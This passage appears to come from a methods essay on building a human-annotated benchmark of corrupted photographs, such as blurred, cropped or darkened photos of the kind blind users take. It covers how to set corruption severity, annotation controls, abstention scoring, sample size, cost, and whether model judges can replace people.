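Equal groups make it possible to publish a retained-answer rate for each kind of question. They don't reflect how often people ask each kind, but anyone who knows what their own users ask can weight the groups accordingly. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, for example, 69 percent of blind and low-vision participants said they mostly or always relied on AI alone to read a food label, but only 28 percent did so for expiration dates.

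Yes/no questions are best avoided because people guess many of them correctly. The photographs could come from VizWiz itself. Garg and colleagues' rule for high-quality photographs selected 2,599 from the training set, many with a real user's question. However, VizWiz is public, so a model may have seen the clean photograph and its answers in training.

### Corruptions, with severity set by people

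Five corruptions at three severities make 15 combinations, or cells:

- blur
- cropping, in a random direction so that it doesn't always remove the answer
- obstruction, with a blurred finger shape entering from one edge
- darkness
- blur and cropping together

Rotation isn't on the list because people can turn a picture back. A suite can include rotation and keep the original answers after a small check. Distance is a good candidate for a sixth corruption. VizWiz workers had no box to tick for it, but participants in Garg and colleagues' survey rated its effect on captions at 3.45 out of 4, almost as high as framing (3.54) and blur (3.50). A program can imitate distance by shrinking the picture.

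Existing suites set severity by the filter's parameters, such as the radius of a blur, and the resulting levels aren't comparable. Kang and colleagues used four levels, numbered 10 to 70, and report how many pictures their annotators rejected as uninterpretable:

| Corruption | Level 10 | Level 30 | Level 50 | Level 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 7.8% | 32.7% | 64.9% | 82.7% |
| Darkening | 3.2% | 7.2% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
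| Motion blur | 2.2% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 11.2% |
| Noise | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.4% |

At level 70, therefore, an occluded picture is nearly useless, while a noisy one is perfectly usable. Making 10 percent of the pictures uninterpretable would require covering about 12 percent of the area, reducing the brightness to about 66 percent, or applying a motion blur about 32 pixels long. These three values are interpolated.

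In *SnapBench*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in a test of image search. They checked 750 pictures at the strongest of three corruption levels. People could identify the target in only 10 percent of pictures with mosaics, watermarks, low light, downscaling or cropping, compared with 95 percent of those with compression, motion blur or rotation. The first five corruptions accounted for 89 percent of the accuracy lost, so an average across corruptions at that level mostly measures missing evidence.

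The protocol instead defines severity by the share of photographs that at least two of five people call unrecognizable, the VizWiz rule. Reasonable targets are 5, 15 and 45 percent. The middle target matches the rate for VizWiz as a whole (14.8 percent), and the highest is close to its rate for dark or obstructed photographs. To find the settings that meet these targets, the developers run a pilot with 40 other photographs and five strengths of each single corruption, then interpolate as above. The combined corruption needs its own adjustment, since blur and cropping together, each at its middle setting, will probably make more than 15 percent of photographs unrecognizable.

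Severity should depend on whether people can recognize the picture. If the developers instead tuned the blur until people could no longer answer a quarter of the questions, the retained-answer rate would be 75 percent by design, so it would not measure the blur's effect.

Whether a picture counts as unreadable shouldn't depend on a model either. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) corrupts each picture more and more until the tested model stops recognizing what it shows, then counts the picture as a failure of visual evidence. This suits the study's purpose of sorting one model's errors by cause. In a corruption suite it would be circular, because every picture the model failed on would count as unreadable, even if a person could read it easily.

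### What the annotators do

Five people answer each question about each corrupted photograph:

1. The annotator sees the photograph and the question, and can zoom in and rotate the picture. The instructions mention that some pictures are damaged, but not how.
2. The annotator writes a short answer, "unsuitable image" or "unanswerable", with the definitions that Gurari and colleagues used.
3. Anyone who gives an answer also marks whether they saw it in the picture or guessed.
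4. The software locks the reply.

Gurari and colleagues asked workers how sure they were of each answer. Asking whether they saw the answer is more useful here, because someone can be sure of a guess. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) offers a model for the instructions, since its annotators had to judge only by what was visible in the image, not by what such scenes usually contain. Completing "Tid" to "Tide" would count as seeing, while inferring tomato soup from a red can would count as guessing.

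No annotator should see two versions of the same photograph, because someone who has read a label in the clean version will recognize that label through heavy blur. If each photograph has 15 corrupted versions and a clean one, the developers can divide 80 annotators into 16 groups of five and give each group a different version of every photograph. Each annotator then makes 200 judgments, which takes about 2.6 hours at the pace of the VizWiz workers (derived).

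Annotators also shouldn't see a suggested answer before they reply. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), annotators saw a model's answer and marked it correct or incorrect. They agreed on 98.3 percent of the judgments, but this measures how consistently people check an answer, which is easier than finding it in a damaged picture. Kang and colleagues' second step, revealing the old answer after locking the reply, helps identify different wordings of the same answer. The old answer shouldn't override the locked reply, because blurred letters often seem legible once the annotator knows what they say.

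A separate group of five people sees each corrupted photograph without a question and either describes it or marks it unrecognizable. These judgments confirm the severity levels and allow a comparison with VizWiz, but they can't replace the answers. Kang and colleagues' annotators judged only 2.4 percent of the pictures with the strongest noise uninterpretable, yet the original answer failed for 7.6 percent of the audited sample (derived), apparently under the same noise.

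For quality control, the developers can require experienced annotators. Chiu and colleagues accepted only workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 95 percent. The developers should also include a few completely gray pictures. An annotator who claims to read a label in one of these is guessing or has pasted the question into a chatbot.

### Two controls

In the first control, five new people per question see the clean photograph and follow the same instructions. Without this control, one can't tell whether blur made a question unanswerable or people would have disagreed on the answer anyway. The original dataset's answers aren't a good substitute, because the workers who gave them may have had no "unsuitable image" option or had to answer every question. If ten of 200 questions already fail on the clean photographs, those ten shouldn't count as failures caused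 by blur.

For the second control, five more people see only the question and write their best guess. If three of the guesses match the clean answer, a correct reply to the blurred picture is weak evidence that the answer is still visible, and the suite should report that question separately.

Each tested model should also answer the questions without the image, because models can guess things that people can't. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) gave three models about 263,000 visual questions without any visual input. All three failed on 55.3 percent, so at least one model answered each of the other 44.7 percent correctly (derived). Some of those answers were surely lucky, but there were so many that an unscreened benchmark could easily count guesses as evidence that a model used the image.

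A model's score without the image is only a rough estimate of how often it guesses correctly on damaged pictures. Seeing a red can may help it guess, but a misleading smear can make it do worse than it would with no picture. In Kang and colleagues' tests, where models also had sound and text, accuracy averaged 1.9 points higher when the picture was removed than when it was corrupted. With the human labels, we can measure lucky guesses directly by counting how often the model matches the original answer on questions that people could no longer answer.

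### Publishing votes instead of one label

For each question and cell, the suite publishes how many annotators gave each answer, how many wrote "unsuitable image" and how many wrote "unanswerable". The main label uses a threshold of three out of five, the nearest equivalent of the VizWiz half rule. Users can apply a different threshold to the published counts.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose the votes for 200 questions at one blur level come out like this (all numbers are invented):

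| Annotators who gave up | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 110 | 24 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 24 |

| Threshold | Unanswerable questions | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 5 | 66 | 33% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 50 | 25% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 36 | 18% |

If a model beats its competitors at only one of these thresholds, the ranking depends on the borderline questions. Any extra money is also best spent on the 30 questions with two or three votes. Adding five annotators for each of them would require 150 more judgments in this cell, compared with 1,000 to double the number of annotators for every question.

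If a crop has removed an expiration date, annotators will probably write "unanswerable", but the clean control shows that the date was there. The control also shows when corruption has changed the answer. If most people call a shirt green in the clean photograph and gray in the dark one, the question is still answerable, but "gray" becomes the correct answer for the dark photograph's cell.

### Answers that become coarser

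Counting only the people who give up would miss many lost answers. Suppose five people per blur level answer "What kind of soup is this?" (the counts are invented):

| Blur | "Tomato soup" | "Soup" | "Can" | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The question would count as answerable at every level, although most people couldn't tell the kind once the blur reached medium. This is a common problem in practice. Garg and colleagues asked participants how often they encountered various errors, and the most frequent was an accurate caption that lacked critical information.

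The developers should therefore decide in advance how much detail each question requires, ideally with blind reviewers. Garg and colleagues' division of a label into product, brand and variety works well for packages. The soup question requires the variety, so it counts as unanswerable at medium blur and above. "What is this?" might require only the product, in which case "soup" would be enough.

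A second score can give models credit for the most specific answer that at least three of the five people reached. At medium blur, four people answered "soup" or something more specific, so a model that says "soup" has done as well as most of them. A model that says "tomato soup" may have read the label better than they did, or it may have guessed from the color. The suite should list such answers separately instead of counting them as errors.

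*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* grouped answers by meaning, so votes for "soda" and "soft drink" were counted together. This protocol also needs to group different wordings of an answer, but it must keep "soup" separate from "tomato soup", because merging them would hide the loss of detail.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the same 200 questions are asked about clean photographs and about copies at one blur level. People can answer 190 of them from the clean photographs and 150 from the blurred ones. Given the blurred photographs, a model gets 120 of those 150 right. On the other 50, it declines to answer 20 times and matches the original answer by luck 6 times.

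| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usual score | (120 + 6) / 200 | 63% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 120 / 150 | 80% |
| Abstention on unanswerable questions | 20 / 50 | 40% |
| Wrong answers to unanswerable questions | 24 / 50 | 48% |

The model read 80 percent of what people could still read in the blurred pictures, so the usual score of 63 percent understates its reading ability. Its larger problem was giving a specific wrong answer to nearly half of the questions that nobody could answer. The usual score counts these 24 answers the same as the 20 times the model declined. Even a model that matched people perfectly and always declined when they did would score only 75 percent by this measure.

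The clean control shows that blur removed 40 answers, assuming everyone who could answer a question from the blurred photograph could also answer it from the clean one. The other ten questions had no agreed answer even with the clean photographs, so the retained-answer rate is 150/190, or 79 percent, rather than 75 percent. If the model also answered the questions from the clean photographs, its drop in accuracy could be divided between lost answers and model errors.

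An abstention rate of 40 percent on unanswerable questions means little without the rate on answerable ones, since a model that always declines would reach 100 percent. If 9 of this model's 30 errors on answerable questions were refusals, it wrongly declined 6 percent of the answerable questions, and 20 of its 29 refusals were correct.

Reporting separate rates lets whoever uses the results decide how much credit declining deserves, which depends on the use. If a model declines to name a medicine, the user has to take another photograph, but a wrong name could do real harm. *VB* instead combines the results into one score, with 0.25 points for declining, none for a wrong answer and, for a correct one, the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. Its questions are yes/no, so a coin flip stated with full confidence scores 0.5 points on average (derived), and under this rule alone such guessing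 scores higher than declining.

### Sample size

A rate estimated from 200 questions is fairly imprecise. For an unanswerable rate of 25 percent, the 95 percent margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{200}} \approx 0.06$$

or about 6 points in either direction. The true rate for similar questions could easily be 20 or 30 percent. With two questions per photograph, the margin is a little wider, because a badly blurred photograph can remove both answers at once.

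The model's results are based on fewer questions. Its 80 percent accuracy on 150 questions has a margin of about 6 points, and its 40 percent abstention rate on 50 questions has a margin of about 14 (both derived). At mild severity, where people might find only ten questions unanswerable, an abstention rate would be nearly meaningless. For each group of 50 questions that need similar detail, an unanswerable rate of 25 percent has a margin of about 12 points (derived). That is precise enough to show that small print disappears before color does, but not to compare how two kinds of blur affect small print.

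Halving a margin of error takes four times as many questions. Using the same 200 questions in all 15 cells makes the cells easier to compare, because each has the same mix of easy and hard questions, but it doesn't make the questions more representative.

### Cost

Fifteen cells of 200 questions with five judgments each make 15,000 judgments. At the $0.132 per judgment that Chiu and colleagues paid in 2020, they would cost $1,980. Their workers spent 47 seconds on average, so the pay was about $10 an hour (derived). Anyone building a suite now should choose an hourly wage first and work out the price per judgment from it. The table includes $20 an hour as an illustration, without platform fees (all figures are derived and rounded):

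| Part | Judgments | At the 2020 rate | At $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs with questions | 15,000 | $1,980 | $3,917 |
| Clean photographs with questions | 1,000 | $132 | $261 |
| Questions alone | 1,000 | $132 | $261 |
| Recognizability of 100 photographs in 15 cells | 7,500 | $990 | $1,958 |
| Pilot to set severity | 4,000 | $528 | $1,044 |
| Total | 28,500 | $3,762 | $7,442 |

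The 47 seconds include writing a caption of at least eight words, so a short answer may take less time, although searching a dark photograph for small print may take more.

A larger suite would cost more, but still not a great deal. Sui and colleagues used 19 corruptions at five severities, which makes 95 cells. With 200 questions in each, the answers alone would take 95,000 judgments and cost $12,540 at the 2020 rate (derived). Developers could save most of that by checking the strongest level first, then checking milder levels only for corruptions that made questions unanswerable. Kang and colleagues' annotators rejected so few pictures with noise or reduced resolution, even at the strongest level, that checking the milder levels in full would have added little.

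### Whether models can replace annotators

Models can do some of this work, particularly when it only involves text, such as deciding whether "soft drink" and "soda" are the same answer or whether a long reply declines the question. In *AmbiSteer* (2026), a language model judged whether replies to ambiguous questions asked for clarification or listed several interpretations. It agreed with two human annotators 89 to 91 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (91 to 97 percent), though each comparison used only 100 replies.

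Model judges are riskier when answers differ only in small details. Garg and colleagues checked captions by hand partly because model judges can be too lenient about slightly wrong descriptions, such as "Diet Coke" for Coke Zero. After working out shared rules, their four coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.859, where 1 is perfect agreement. For coarser answers, a model could sort the obvious matches and leave the rest to people.

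A second model isn't a reliable check on the first. *VRIQ* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge whether models had described puzzle images correctly, and it agreed with people on 92.8 percent of 1,045 descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8, from a different company, agreed with GPT-5.2 on 97.4 percent. If both percentages refer to the same descriptions, the two models gave the same judgment and contradicted the human label on at least 4.6 percent of them (derived), which is well over half of GPT-5.2's disagreements with people. Some of the human labels may have been wrong, but it is equally possible that the models make the same mistakes.

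Using models to decide whether an answer is still visible is a much bigger problem. If a model can't read a blurred label that people can read, and marks the question unanswerable, every model with the same weakness will get credit for declining to answer. The benchmark would then miss the errors it is supposed to find. Madhusudhan and colleagues acknowledged a similar bias in MM-AQA.

Models are also a poor source of vote counts. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best vision-language models struggled to reproduce the distribution of people's answers to visual questions. Asking one model five times measures how much its replies vary, which may not match how often five people would disagree about a faint label.

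Anyone who tries a model annotator anyway should compare it with people on each label separately. If 25 percent of the questions are unanswerable, a program that labels every question answerable agrees with people 75 percent of the time, and on the clean photographs in the worked example it would agree 95 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, but its value depends on how much chance agreement one expects. *Seeing is not Enough* reports 86 percent agreement between human annotators and assumes that chance would produce 50 percent, which gives a kappa of 0.72. With a 75 to 25 split, chance would produce 62.5 percent, and the same 86 percent would give a kappa of 0.63 (derived).

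One use of models is less circular, because their successes are more informative than their failures. If a model outside the test reads "light red kidney beans" from a blurred can and can't guess it without the picture, the information must still be in the image. The developers could ask two people instead of five to confirm that the answer is visible, and keep five for all other cases. If this worked for 60 percent of the 3,000 combinations of question and cell, it would save 5,400 judgments, or about $713 at the 2020 rate (derived). For a suite of this size, that saving is hardly worth the risk that the two annotators miss a borderline case.
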